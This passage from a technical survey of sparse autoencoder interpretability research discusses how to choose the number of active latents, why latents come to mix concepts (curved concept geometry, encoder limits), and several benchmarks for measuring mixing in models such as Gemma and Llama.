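If both too low and too high an L0 cause mixing, signs of mixing might reveal the correct value. The first version of the paper used a measure called the decoder projection score:

1. Take an activation from the training data and project it onto the decoder direction of every latent, including those that do not fire. All decoder directions have length one.
2. Sort the resulting numbers from largest to smallest.
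3. Record the number at rank n, where n is far larger than any plausible L0.
4. Average this number over many activations.
5. Repeat the procedure for SAEs trained with different L0 values, and look for the lowest score.

A latent far down the list should be unrelated to the input. If it is pure, its projection should be close to zero. If it contains bits of many other concepts, some of those are probably present in the input and the projection will tend to be further from zero, so a high score suggests mixing.

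Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the score works best when the rank n is about half the number of latents, which is slightly puzzling. If the projections were spread evenly around zero, the middle one would be near zero however much mixing there was. The score at that rank must therefore depend on how unevenly the projections are spread around zero, as well as how widely.

The revised version replaces this score with a simpler one that needs only the decoder. It is the average absolute cosine between the decoder directions of all pairs of latents:

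c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

Two latents that have absorbed the same third concept are no longer perpendicular. For example, if two latents of length one each contain 0.3 of a common concept and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine is 0.09. The absolute value keeps positive and negative cosines from cancelling out. In the model with 50 concepts, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11 across five training runs.

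The accompanying proof shows that, if the true concepts are perpendicular, c increases when several latents take in the same concept. It doesn't cover mixing in which the latents share no concept. If one latent combined A with B and another combined C with D, the two would still be perpendicular and c would be zero. A correct SAE could also have a high c if the network gives related concepts similar directions, as the decomposition of the Einstein latent suggests it might. Such overlaps matter less when we compare SAEs of the same size on the same layer, because they are the same for every SAE.

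### Results for Gemma and Llama

To apply the measure to language models, the team trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b, with three training runs at each of many L0 values. They compared c with results from sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents predict a labelled concept. The probing benchmark, from Kantamneni and colleagues, has more than 100 tasks.

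For Llama, c had a clear minimum, much as in the artificial data. For Gemma, c rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range above that, with its minimum somewhere in the flat range. In both models, c began to rise as L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best near that value.

The team trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b with a billion tokens. c was lowest when about 200 latents fired per token in BatchTopK SAEs, and about 250 to 300 in JumpReLU SAEs. For BatchTopK, the original projection score gave 200 to 250 latents at every rank they tried.

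Two independent signs agree, which is good evidence that an L0 of 10 or 20 is too low for these SAEs, but weaker evidence that 200 is the right value. For Gemma's layer 5, the team used the point where the curve bends, which is harder to locate than the minimum they used in the artificial data. The differences in probing are also modest, with F1 scores for probes with 16 latents on layer 12 varying by less than 0.1 over the whole range of L0. Probing may also improve with L0 because more active latents carry more information about the input, even if they mix concepts. The decline in probing performance above an L0 of 200 is stronger evidence, because extra information cannot explain it.

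Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong, especially low ones, and advise combining it with probing where labelled data exist. It may be most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where few concepts are labelled. Using c requires training many SAEs. They tried adjusting L0 automatically during training instead, which worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of manual tuning on language models.

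If an L0 of 200 is roughly right, many SAEs in current use are too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked up the L0 of public SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and found that most were below 100. Excess sparsity could affect steering, in which researchers add a latent's decoder direction to a model's activations to change its output. If the latent is a mixture, steering adds several concepts at once, perhaps in combinations that never occur in text. They suspect that this is one reason steering with SAEs has had disappointing results, but they did not test it.

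### Too dense for some latents and too sparse for others

The team also looked at the full distribution of projections for four BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12, with L0 values of 10, 200, 750 and 2,000. At an L0 of 10 or 2,000, the projections spread widely around zero, which suggests mixing. At 200, the spread was much narrower. At 750, most projections were closer to zero than at 200, but a large group had values above 10.

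Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. After training, a BatchTopK SAE applies one threshold to all its latents. Suppose one latent has a value of 2 when its concept is present and at most 0.5 otherwise, because of overlaps with other concepts. A second latent has a value of 10 when its concept is present and up to 4 otherwise. No threshold suits both latents. At 1.5, the second often fires when its concept is absent, and raising the threshold to 5 fixes this but stops the first from ever firing.

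The encoder bias can partly fix this. Subtracting 3 from the second latent brings its false values down to at most 1, so a threshold of 1.5 suits both latents. But the second latent then has a value of 7 instead of 10 when its concept is present, so the SAE underestimates the concept's strength. Consistent with this use of the bias, the encoder biases of BatchTopK SAEs varied far more between latents than those of JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent.

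JumpReLU SAEs also did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing when L0 was high, and their thresholds varied more as L0 rose. Both observations fit the explanation, but the large projections at 750 could have another cause. For example, many spare latents may have settled near a single direction in which all activations are large. To test between these explanations, researchers could check whether the latents with large projections respond to recognisable concepts when given a higher threshold.

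### How L1, BatchTopK and JumpReLU compare

The way a design limits firing affects the kind of mixing it permits. A strong L1 penalty can remove the mixing of positively correlated concepts, as the single-latent experiments showed, but it does not remove the other kinds of hedging. It also encourages partial absorption.

BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents and does not penalise strong activations. If that number is too low, the SAE can represent the concepts that are left out only by mixing them. If it is too high, nothing discourages the SAE from using unnecessary latents.

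JumpReLU SAEs are trained with a fixed penalty for each active latent, and the number of active latents can vary. When the team trained them on the 50 artificial concepts, L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalty weights. The team attributes this to a training method from Anthropic, in which the gradient for the thresholds also adjusts the other weights.

The artificial data probably also helped JumpReLU find the correct L0. If a concept has strength 1, its latent removes about 1 from the squared error whenever the concept is present. Once every concept present has an active latent, another latent removes almost nothing. With a penalty of λ per active latent, any λ well above 0 and well below 1 therefore leads to the same L0. Concepts in a language model probably range from strong to barely detectable, so L0 would fall steadily as λ rose. The result on artificial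 data therefore does not guarantee that JumpReLU finds the correct L0 of a real model. At low L0, JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma had the same high c and poor probing results as BatchTopK SAEs.

In their hedging study, Chanin and colleagues varied L0 from about 5 to 200 on Gemma-2-2b and found only a minor effect on the hedging degree, mostly at very low L0 in BatchTopK SAEs. This seems to contradict the claim that a low L0 damages every latent, but the hedging degree measures how far old latents move when an SAE gets new ones. If two concepts already have latents that cannot both fire, adding 64 latents for other concepts does not remove the reason for mixing them. The hedging degree would then not capture most of the mixing that a low L0 causes.

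### First letters: precision against recall

The first-letter experiments by Chanin and colleagues point to a lower L0. They used JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from the Gemma Scope collection. For each letter, they selected the latent whose encoder direction was closest to that of a probe trained on the full activations, then measured how well the latent recognised tokens starting with that letter. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. No SAE did as well as the probe.

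The letter latents had high precision but low recall at low L0, and low precision but high recall at high L0. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so it peaks at an intermediate L0. For example, a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.5 give an F1 of 0.66, and swapping the two values gives the same result, while 0.8 for both gives 0.8.

Recall is low partly because absorption is more frequent at low L0. It is also low because few latents can fire on each token, so a latent for the first letter fires only if it is among the most useful ones there. As L0 rises, weaker signals are enough to make a latent fire, and some of these come from other concepts with overlapping directions.

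Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal L0 from these averages, because the best value differs between letters. Many letters had their highest F1 at an L0 of about 30 to 50, but rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 tested.

Z's rarity may be the reason. Suppose a latent fires on every token that starts with its letter, but also on 1% of other tokens. Its precision is 92% if 10% of tokens start with that letter, but only 33% if 0.5% do. A rare concept therefore needs a stricter threshold to reach the same precision, and a low L0 tends to provide one.

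The best L0 also depends on how the latents are used. When the team edited activations to make the model name a different first letter, the edits worked best at an L0 of about 75 to 150, which is higher than the best range for recognising letters in the same early layers. An edit needs a latent that has the right decoder direction. Whether the latent fires on exactly the right words matters less, because the researcher sets its activation by hand.

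### Why the two optima differ

Both sets of experiments used Gemma-2-2b, but one supports an L0 of 25 to 100 and the other supports an L0 of about 200. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

The most important difference is probably the number of latents each test uses. The first-letter score depends on a single latent, which has to achieve precision and recall on its own. The probes on layer 12 could combine 16 latents. If a latent for "short" has absorbed the letter S, a probe can include both latents, and if a latent fires on the wrong words, the probe can subtract another latent that identifies those words. Errors in a single latent therefore matter less, and the probe benefits from the extra information at a higher L0. The first version of *Sparse but Wrong* also reported probes with one latent. Those results agreed better with c than with the projection score,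 while the reverse was true for 16 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not know whether this difference was meaningful.

The two tests also cover different concepts. First letters are 26 closely related properties of single tokens, and every word that starts with a letter is a child that can absorb it. The probing benchmark covers a much broader range, so its average is a better measure of an SAE as a whole. The SAEs differ too, in width, training data and design. Running both tests on the same set of SAEs would show how much of the gap comes from the tests themselves, but nobody has done this.

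Neither test measures purity directly. A latent that contains a tenth of an unrelated concept may still be a very good classifier for its letter, because that concept is seldom strong enough to change the result. The F1 for first letters can therefore peak at an L0 where the decoder directions are already noticeably mixed, which would reconcile the two findings.

### Whether a real model has one correct L0

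In the artificial data, the correct L0 is the average number of concepts present, which the designer sets by assigning probabilities to the concepts. For example, the benchmark *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. There are at least three reasons to doubt that a language model has a single correct L0.

A comma in a list may involve far fewer concepts than the last word of a legal argument, but TopK SAEs use the same number of latents for both. The other designs let the number vary, and *SoftSAE* (2026) goes further by training an SAE to choose it for each input. The chosen number closely tracked the complexity of texts and images, and the SAE reconstructed activations about as well as strong alternatives. This supports the view that a fixed number per input is wrong. It does not show that the chosen numbers equal the numbers of concepts, because a complex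 input could also need more latents for its reconstruction if those latents were mixed.

The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. In the experiments with 5 and 50 concepts, the SAE had exactly one latent per concept. If only half the concepts have a latent, an SAE with pure latents can represent only that half, so an L0 equal to the full number of concepts present would be too high. An estimate of 200 for an SAE with 32,768 latents may therefore not apply to one with 4,096 or a million.

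Finally, the count depends on what we treat as a concept. A blue square might be one concept or two, and the word "short" might be one concept or several, such as its first letter, part of speech and meaning. An SAE with a separate latent for each property of the word needs a higher L0 than one with a single latent for the word, but both can reconstruct the activation equally well. Researchers who search for the correct L0 are therefore also choosing how finely to divide the network's activity into concepts, and they cannot determine from c or a probing score which division the network uses.

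## Concepts that are not single directions, and encoders too simple to separate them

In the experiments on hedging, absorption and L0, every artificial concept was a single direction. Some concepts in language models seem not to be single directions, and an SAE can represent them only piece by piece. The SAE's encoder is also limited because it computes all latent activations in one step. It can activate the wrong latents even when the decoder has the right directions.

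### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B that need more than one dimension. They found that the activations for the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, and the activations for the months also form a circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday.

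Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0). An SAE with four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, can reconstruct every day exactly. The latent that points right fires on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, and the one that points up fires on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, so both look mixed. An SAE with seven latents can use one latent for each day, with only one active at a time. These latents are pure, but none represents the day of the week in general, and their activations don't show that Tuesday follows Monday.

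Seven latents would also miss something if the positions between two days had meaning. Engels and colleagues thought these positions might, because mentioning an early hour moved a day's activation towards the previous day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by moving an early-layer activation in equal steps along a smooth curve through the average activations of the seven days. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between.

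The hour shifted the activations along the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move out of the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. Seven separate latents may therefore describe weekdays quite accurately. Gupta and colleagues studied only this concept, which has seven values, and a continuous concept such as colour could behave differently.

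### Many latents for one curved concept

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, examines how SAEs represent continuous concepts. The team trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. Adding latents lowered the loss slightly, because each latent could then cover a shorter arc, and this levelled off only after dozens of latents. Some other shapes could take up many thousands of latents.

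Latents that each cover a short arc are not mixed, but they leave fewer latents for rarer concepts. To estimate how many fewer, the team assumed that the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as 1/i^(1+α), and that n latents reduce the loss on a concept to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts with at least one latent grows in proportion to the number of latents N. If β is smaller, the best SAE devotes most of its latents to the most common concepts, and the number of concepts covered grows only as

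N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, an SAE with ten times as many latents covers only 6.8 times as many concepts. In one simulation where only the most common concept was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found just three million concepts.

An SAE like this would lack latents for many rare concepts however wide it was, and missing latents cause hedging. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, because they don't know α or β for a language model. When their points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped dividing the shape into small pieces and the loss levelled off early. Concepts that vary in strength may therefore not cause this problem.

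Their model assumes that each latent serves only one concept, so it cannot produce mixed latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, did observe mixing when they combined several known curved shapes in 128 dimensions. SAEs with 512 latents represented the shapes best when about four latents could fire. Unrelated shapes shared latents when fewer could fire, while allowing more made individual latents less specific and caused many redundant ones to fire at each point. An L0 that was too low or too high therefore made the SAEs worse, as it does with single directions.

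### What each SAE design can isolate

The design of an SAE determines which sets of inputs a latent can pick out. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates exceeds a threshold, so all the inputs it fires on lie on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie along the same direction at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. A latent can fire for the third alone, or for the first alone if its encoder points the other way. No latent can fire for the second alone, because any flat boundary with the second on its firing side also has the first or third on that side.

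*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* gives the general condition for isolating a concept in a ReLU SAE. The condition uses convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them. A single latent can isolate a concept only if the hull of the concept's examples doesn't touch the hull of all other inputs. A group of latents that must all fire together can isolate it if no other input lies inside or on the edge of the concept's hull. Two latents can therefore isolate the concept at distance 2. But if a concept forms a ring around another concept, no number of latents firing together can isolate the ring.

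*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested several SAE designs on two-dimensional clusters of points, each representing one concept. For a cluster far from the origin, which a straight line can separate from the others, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents with an F1 of 1. For a cluster that no straight line can separate, their F1 never exceeded 0.5. For example, a latent scores 0.5 if it fires on the whole cluster and on twice as many points outside it.

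In a TopK SAE, a latent fires only if it is among the k strongest. This makes the region of inputs where it fires more flexible and lets the SAE separate concepts by angle, but the TopK SAE still did rather poorly on both clusters. Another weakness is that it uses the same number of latents for every concept. A second experiment used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of the variation within a cluster only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the more complex clusters, but when they used many latents overall, the same latents often fired for several clusters.

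The team also trained SAEs on a small language model for an artificial grammar and on an image model. ReLU and JumpReLU latents matched some parts of speech and some image classes much better than others. The purest latents came from SpaDE, a design by Hindupur and colleagues in which latents respond to the distance between an activation and a learned point.

All of these experiments involve mutually exclusive concepts, but a token in a language model usually involves many concepts at once, so its activation is more like a sum of concepts than a member of one cluster. The results show that each design misses some kinds of concepts, but not how many of a language model's concepts are of those kinds.

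### Right directions, wrong latents

An encoder can fail even when every concept is a single direction and the decoder is correct. One example uses the three arrows A, B and C from the first section, which are 120 degrees apart. At most two of the concepts occur together, at varying strengths, and the encoder direction for A is A itself.

| Concepts present | Activation | Reading for A | Should the latent for A fire? |
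|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1, B at 3 | (−0.5, 2.60) | −0.5 | yes |
| A at 1, C at 3 | (−0.5, −2.60) | −0.5 | yes |
| B at 0.5, C at 0.5 | (−0.5, 0) | −0.5 | no |

Without a bias, the latent for A does not fire in any of the three rows, although A is present in the first two. A bias of 0.6 raises every reading to 0.1, so the latent fires in all three rows, including the third, where A is absent. No other encoder direction solves the problem, because the third activation lies halfway between the first two, and any latent that fires on both of them also fires on it.

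An algorithm that searches for the best code for each activation separately can get all three rows right. In the third row, for example, the only way to rebuild the activation from at most two arrows with positive strengths is to use B and C at 0.5 each. Classical sparse coding, an older method, works like this. An SAE avoids the cost of a new search for every input by training one encoder for all of them, which statisticians call amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the loss that this adds:

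gap(x) = loss with the encoder's code − lowest loss of any code with the same decoder

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the amortisation gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an SAE's encoder cannot do this under superposition if two or more concepts can occur together in any combination, even when a search could recover them all. The proof is about recovering every possible combination, so the average gap could still be small if the difficult ones are rare.

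Language models may well store concepts that a search can recover but a purely linear readout cannot. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, consider a million concepts with 100 present at once. Ignoring constant factors, a search needs activations with about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical language model's activations have about 4,000 dimensions, which is between the two.

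O'Neill and colleagues compared encoding methods on artificial data with 16 concepts in eight dimensions, where three concepts were present at a time. They gave each method the true decoder. An encoder with an extra hidden layer matched the true concept strengths nearly 10% better than the SAE's encoder, and searching for the strengths separately for each input did best. Learning to imitate such a search is difficult in general. Nelson and colleagues point out that Gregor and LeCun needed a specialised recurrent network to do this in 2010, even though they could train on correct codes.

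The evidence from GPT-2 small is less clear. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries with 16,896 latents each and scored 500 latents from each by automated interpretation. The median F1 was 0.83 with the extra hidden layer and about 0.6 with the ordinary encoder. Searching for the latents separately for each input also gave about 0.6, even though this method should leave the smallest gap. The team suspects that it did not train the search method well. Alternatively, the extra layer may have improved the scores for a reason unrelated to the gap. The descriptions were also based on each latent's ten strongest activations, so they could easily have missed mixing at lower strengths.

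### Whether a better encoder reduces mixing

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, blame the shared encoder for absorption, splitting, and latents that never fire or fire too often. All of these problems became much less severe when they replaced the encoder partly or entirely with a search for each input. Because a full search is slow, they propose a compromise called LocA-SAE, which divides the latents into groups and gives each group its own encoder. The grouping depends on angular variance, a measure of how much the activations that trigger a latent differ in direction. They treat high angular variance as a sign of mixing, although a latent for a broad concept such as "animal" could have it too.

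A better encoder is unlikely to eliminate absorption, because absorption lowers the loss. Dorrell's result about the "dog" and "labrador" latents, for example, already assumes an encoder with no gap.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder or the dictionary was at fault. They used artificial concepts that were all single directions, and tested the SAEs on combinations of concepts that had not occurred in training. When they searched for codes using the true dictionary, the codes predicted whether a given concept was strongly present with about 97% accuracy, even with 10,000 concepts. When they searched using a trained SAE's dictionary, the results were hardly better than those of the SAE's own encoder, because many decoder directions were wrong. In the conference version of the paper, they had reported that searching helped considerably even with an SAE's dictionary, but in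 the updated version they conclude the opposite.

The encoder could still have caused the dictionary's errors, since an SAE learns the two together. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes a vicious circle in which errors in the code damage the dictionary and a poor dictionary limits what any code can recover. The small experiments by O'Neill and colleagues support this, because training with a search or the extra hidden layer also produced decoder directions about 10% closer to the true ones.

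The advantage seems to fade at larger scale. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues used a search throughout training on 5,000 artificial concepts, the learned directions had a cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the same method beat a TopK SAE on all eight text classification tasks, but by only 1.2 percentage points on average.

### Active latents when the meaning changes slightly

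Adding a concept to a phrase can turn off latents that were already active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, inserted up to five adjectives before a noun, for example changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel", and looked at the latents active on the noun itself. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the original latents no longer fired. The share rose with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer. If the active latents were just a list of the concepts present, adding a concept should not turn any off.

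The active latents also did not match human judgements of similarity. Bolik and colleagues compared words by how much their active latents overlapped. The overlap grouped the words into categories such as birds slightly less well than the raw activations did. Within a category, it was almost unrelated to people's judgements of how typical each member is, such as a robin or a penguin among birds.

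SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed similar losses, so the latents probably weren't lost to absorption, in which a latent for "yellow shovel" might keep the one for "shovel" from activating. Bolik and colleagues also consider the overlap between latent directions too weak an explanation. In artificial data with 70 concepts, each a single direction, sufficiently wide SAEs kept most of their latents when a second concept appeared. Real activations must therefore differ from this simple model in some way.

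The difference isn't necessarily a fault in the SAE. A latent for words that directly follow "a" should stop firing when "yellow" comes in between, and the language model may also predict a different continuation. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used some of that information. The count also treats the loss of a barely active latent as a full loss. The 20% to 60% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many latents are mixed, but it is a good reason not to read the active latents as a list of the concepts a person would see in the phrase.

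### How much of the mixing is due to geometry

Failures that researchers attribute to curved concepts also appear when every concept is a single direction, as in the absorption experiments by Chanin and colleagues. A mixed latent in a language model is therefore not evidence that the concepts behind it are curved. Single directions are enough to explain the best-documented cases, such as the latents for "short" and "rel".

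Geometry alone can also cause failures. In the two-dimensional experiment by Hindupur and colleagues, the concepts never occurred together, so absorption cannot explain the low F1. The latents failed because no straight line could separate the cluster from the rest of the data.

Superposition can cause the same difficulty for an encoder as a curved concept, even when each concept is a single direction. In the example with three arrows, A is a single direction, but the activations that contain A fill a wedge of 240 degrees, which no straight line can separate from the rest. To measure how much curvature adds to the mixing, researchers could create two artificial datasets, one with curved concepts and one with single directions, and compare how mixed the latents become. The concepts would occur at the same frequencies and in the same combinations in both datasets.

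## How mixing is measured in real models

The true concepts of a language model are unknown, so researchers measure mixing in its SAEs using substitutes such as human labels, descriptions from another language model, and the effects of switching latents off. Each substitute detects some kinds of mixing and misses others.

We can compare the measures using an imaginary latent that fires in cookie recipes and in texts about browser cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. It also fires on "oven" and "login", so it does not just track the word "cookie".

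### Latents shared between labelled concepts

A latent that mixes two concepts should be active for both. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured this using datasets labelled by news topic, emotion, part of speech, type of name or encyclopedia category. For each label, they listed the 80 latents with the highest average activation. The overlap is the number of latents on all the lists divided by the number on at least one. If a dataset has two labels and their lists share 20 latents, the overlap is 20/140, or about 14%.

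For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% for individual coordinates of Gemma-2-2B's activations, about 18% for a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents, and even lower for one with 65,000 latents.

A latent counts as shared only if it is on every list. The cookie latent would count if the only labels were "baking" and "web browsing", but not if "sport" were added. A latent on the lists of all 14 encyclopedia categories probably represents something common to all the texts, such as the end of an English sentence. The overlap is therefore a rough measure of firing in unrelated contexts, and it can include latents that represent a general concept rather than a mixture. It also does not take the decoder into account or reveal exceptions.

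Fereidouni and colleagues' second measure takes into account how strongly a latent fires. For a latent and k labels, let fᵢ be the distribution of its activations on texts with label i, and let M be the average of these distributions. The separability of the latent is

D = √( (H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k )

where H is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if the latent behaves the same way for every label and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. An SAE's score is the average over its latents.

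Suppose the cookie latent's activations are evenly spread between 4 and 8 in recipes and between 6 and 10 in texts about browsers. Its separability is then 0.71. If the ranges are instead 2 to 4 and 8 to 10, its separability is a perfect 1, although it still responds to both concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this because the activation's strength shows which concept is present. But the latent adds the same decoder direction in both cases, so the reconstruction contains the same mixture at different strengths.

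The table gives both measures for Gemma-2-2B. The overlap figures come from a variant that does not fix the length of the lists at 80.

| Labels | Overlap: activations | Overlap: 16k SAE | Overlap: 65k SAE | Separability: activations | Separability: 16k SAE | Separability: 65k SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 encyclopedia categories | 11.6% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 7 types of name | 24.2% | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
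| 6 emotions | 37.2% | 14.8% | 7.2% | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 4 news topics | 31.3% | 14.1% | 8.1% | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 4 parts of speech | 42.3% | 19.4% | 13.0% | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The SAEs do much better than the raw activations on both measures, and the larger SAE does better than the smaller one. Sparsity explains part of the larger SAE's lead, because its L0 is 93 and the smaller one's is 116. Another SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 285 had lower separability on all five datasets. If separability changes steadily with the logarithm of L0, the difference in L0 accounts for roughly a third to two thirds of the larger SAE's lead.

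### Removing one concept at a time

Switching off a mixed latent should damage every concept it represents. To test this, Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one label at a time from the model's final layer. They measured selectivity, the drop in the model's accuracy on the target label minus the average drop on the other labels. Unlike overlap and separability, this test depends on what a latent adds to the model's activations as well as when it fires.

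Setting the strongest latents for a label to zero worked badly as a way to target that label alone. For parts of speech in the larger SAE, it lowered accuracy by 68 percentage points on the target label and by just as much on the others. Across all datasets and SAEs, this method was more selective with latents than with raw activations in only 19 of 40 comparisons.

Fereidouni and colleagues therefore propose reducing each activation in proportion to the probability that it came from the target label. For example, if the cookie latent fires at 3, and that value is three times as common in texts about browsers as in recipes, the method cuts the activation by 75% to remove "browser". The method was more selective with latents than with raw activations in 38 of 40 comparisons. For news topics, selectivity was 0.35 with raw activations, 0.58 with the smaller SAE and 0.60 with the larger one.

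Selectivity also rose with separability (correlation 0.77 for methods that reduce activations only partly). This supports the separability score less than it seems to, because the new method exploits the differences in strength that the score measures, and the correlation pools SAEs with raw activations, which differ in many other ways.

On a second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the more selective method did much more damage to the model's predictions. Removing a part of speech through the SAE raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 7.1, compared with only 0.27 when the raw activations were used.

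### Words with several meanings

Ambiguous words let researchers change the meaning while keeping the token constant. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used this in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, with a test called PS-Eval that has 1,112 pairs of sentences sharing a word, such as "space". The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For example, one sentence might be about outer space and the other about the space between someone's teeth.

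One test, run on GPT-2 small, uses pairs of sentences that share a word. The SAE passes if the latent that fires most strongly on that word is the same in both sentences when the word's meanings match, and different when they differ.

An SAE fails PS-Eval on the word "cookie" if the same latent fires most strongly on it in both a recipe and a text about browsers. An SAE with a mixed cookie latent can still pass if it also has separate latents for baked goods and web technology that fire more strongly, so the test misses some mixing. An SAE can also fail because of a latent that isn't mixed, such as one that represents only the word "cookie", if that latent is the strongest in both texts.

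The summary scores are also easy to misread. An SAE that always uses the same latent for a word, whatever the word means, has an accuracy of only 50% but an F1 of 0.67, because it handles every pair with matching meanings correctly. Minegishi and colleagues found that an SAE with random activations did best on specificity, the share of pairs with different meanings that an SAE handles correctly, because its latents almost always differ between the two sentences.

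In experiments by Minegishi and colleagues, accuracy rose with dictionary size and levelled off at about 49,000 latents, 64 times the number of dimensions. SAEs with ordinary ReLU had a higher F1 than JumpReLU SAEs, and TopK SAEs had the lowest. The researchers conclude that designs with a better trade-off between error and sparsity do not necessarily separate meanings better. The ranking may not hold for the SAEs researchers normally use, because the TopK SAEs allowed 96 to 384 active latents and most of the training used text from the same source as the test.

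Specificity improved from about the sixth layer on. It was higher for the output of attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from other words, than for the layer's other outputs. The network probably separates a word's meanings gradually. A latent in an early layer may therefore fire on both meanings of "space" because the network has not yet separated them, in which case the SAE represents the network accurately.

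Minegishi and colleagues also point out that the strongest latent may be unrelated to the word's meaning. It could represent the word's position or grammatical role, for example, and fire in both sentences for that reason.

### Matching latents to annotated attributes

Image datasets often have more detailed labels than text datasets. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes and everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and recorded only whether each latent was active.

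One-to-one matching finds, for each attribute, the latent with the highest F1. Many-to-one matching builds a small group of latents:

1. Choose the latent that best matches the photographs with the attribute.
2. Remove the photographs on which it fires from those still to be explained.
3. Choose the latent that best matches the remaining ones, and repeat, up to three latents in the main experiments.
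4. Stop early if another latent would not improve the F1 of the group, which counts as active if any of its latents fires.

Suppose 100 photographs show a spotted breast, and the best latent fires on 50 of them and on no others. Its F1 is 0.67. If a second latent fires on another 40 without errors, the pair's F1 is 0.95.

Many-to-one matching still works when a concept is split across several latents. It also hides absorption, because the group can include the latents that fire on the exceptions. The one-to-one score falls in both cases, so a gap between the two scores can indicate splitting or absorption. For JumpReLU SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of the birds, many-to-one matching improved from 256 latents up to the largest size, while one-to-one matching slowly got worse, as we would expect if attributes were increasingly split or absorbed.

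The method suits only some kinds of splitting. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly" divided into one latent for stripes and one for the belly. A group of these two latents would be active on every photograph with stripes or a visible belly, but identifying striped bellies would require both latents to be active together.

Matches can also arise by chance, because there are many latents to choose from. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, compared 512 latents for a small language model with artificial copies that had similar correlations but no relation to the labels. Only 129 latents passed the test for a relation to the sentiment of film reviews. The other 383 may represent something else well, but the result shows the risk of picking the best match without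 a control.

A latent can match an attribute reliably without representing it. For example, a latent for a bird species may match "spotted breast" well if that attribute is common in the species. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to change one attribute and keep everything else the same, for example by giving a bird spots. Their score rises if latents matched to the new attribute switch on and those matched to the old one switch off.

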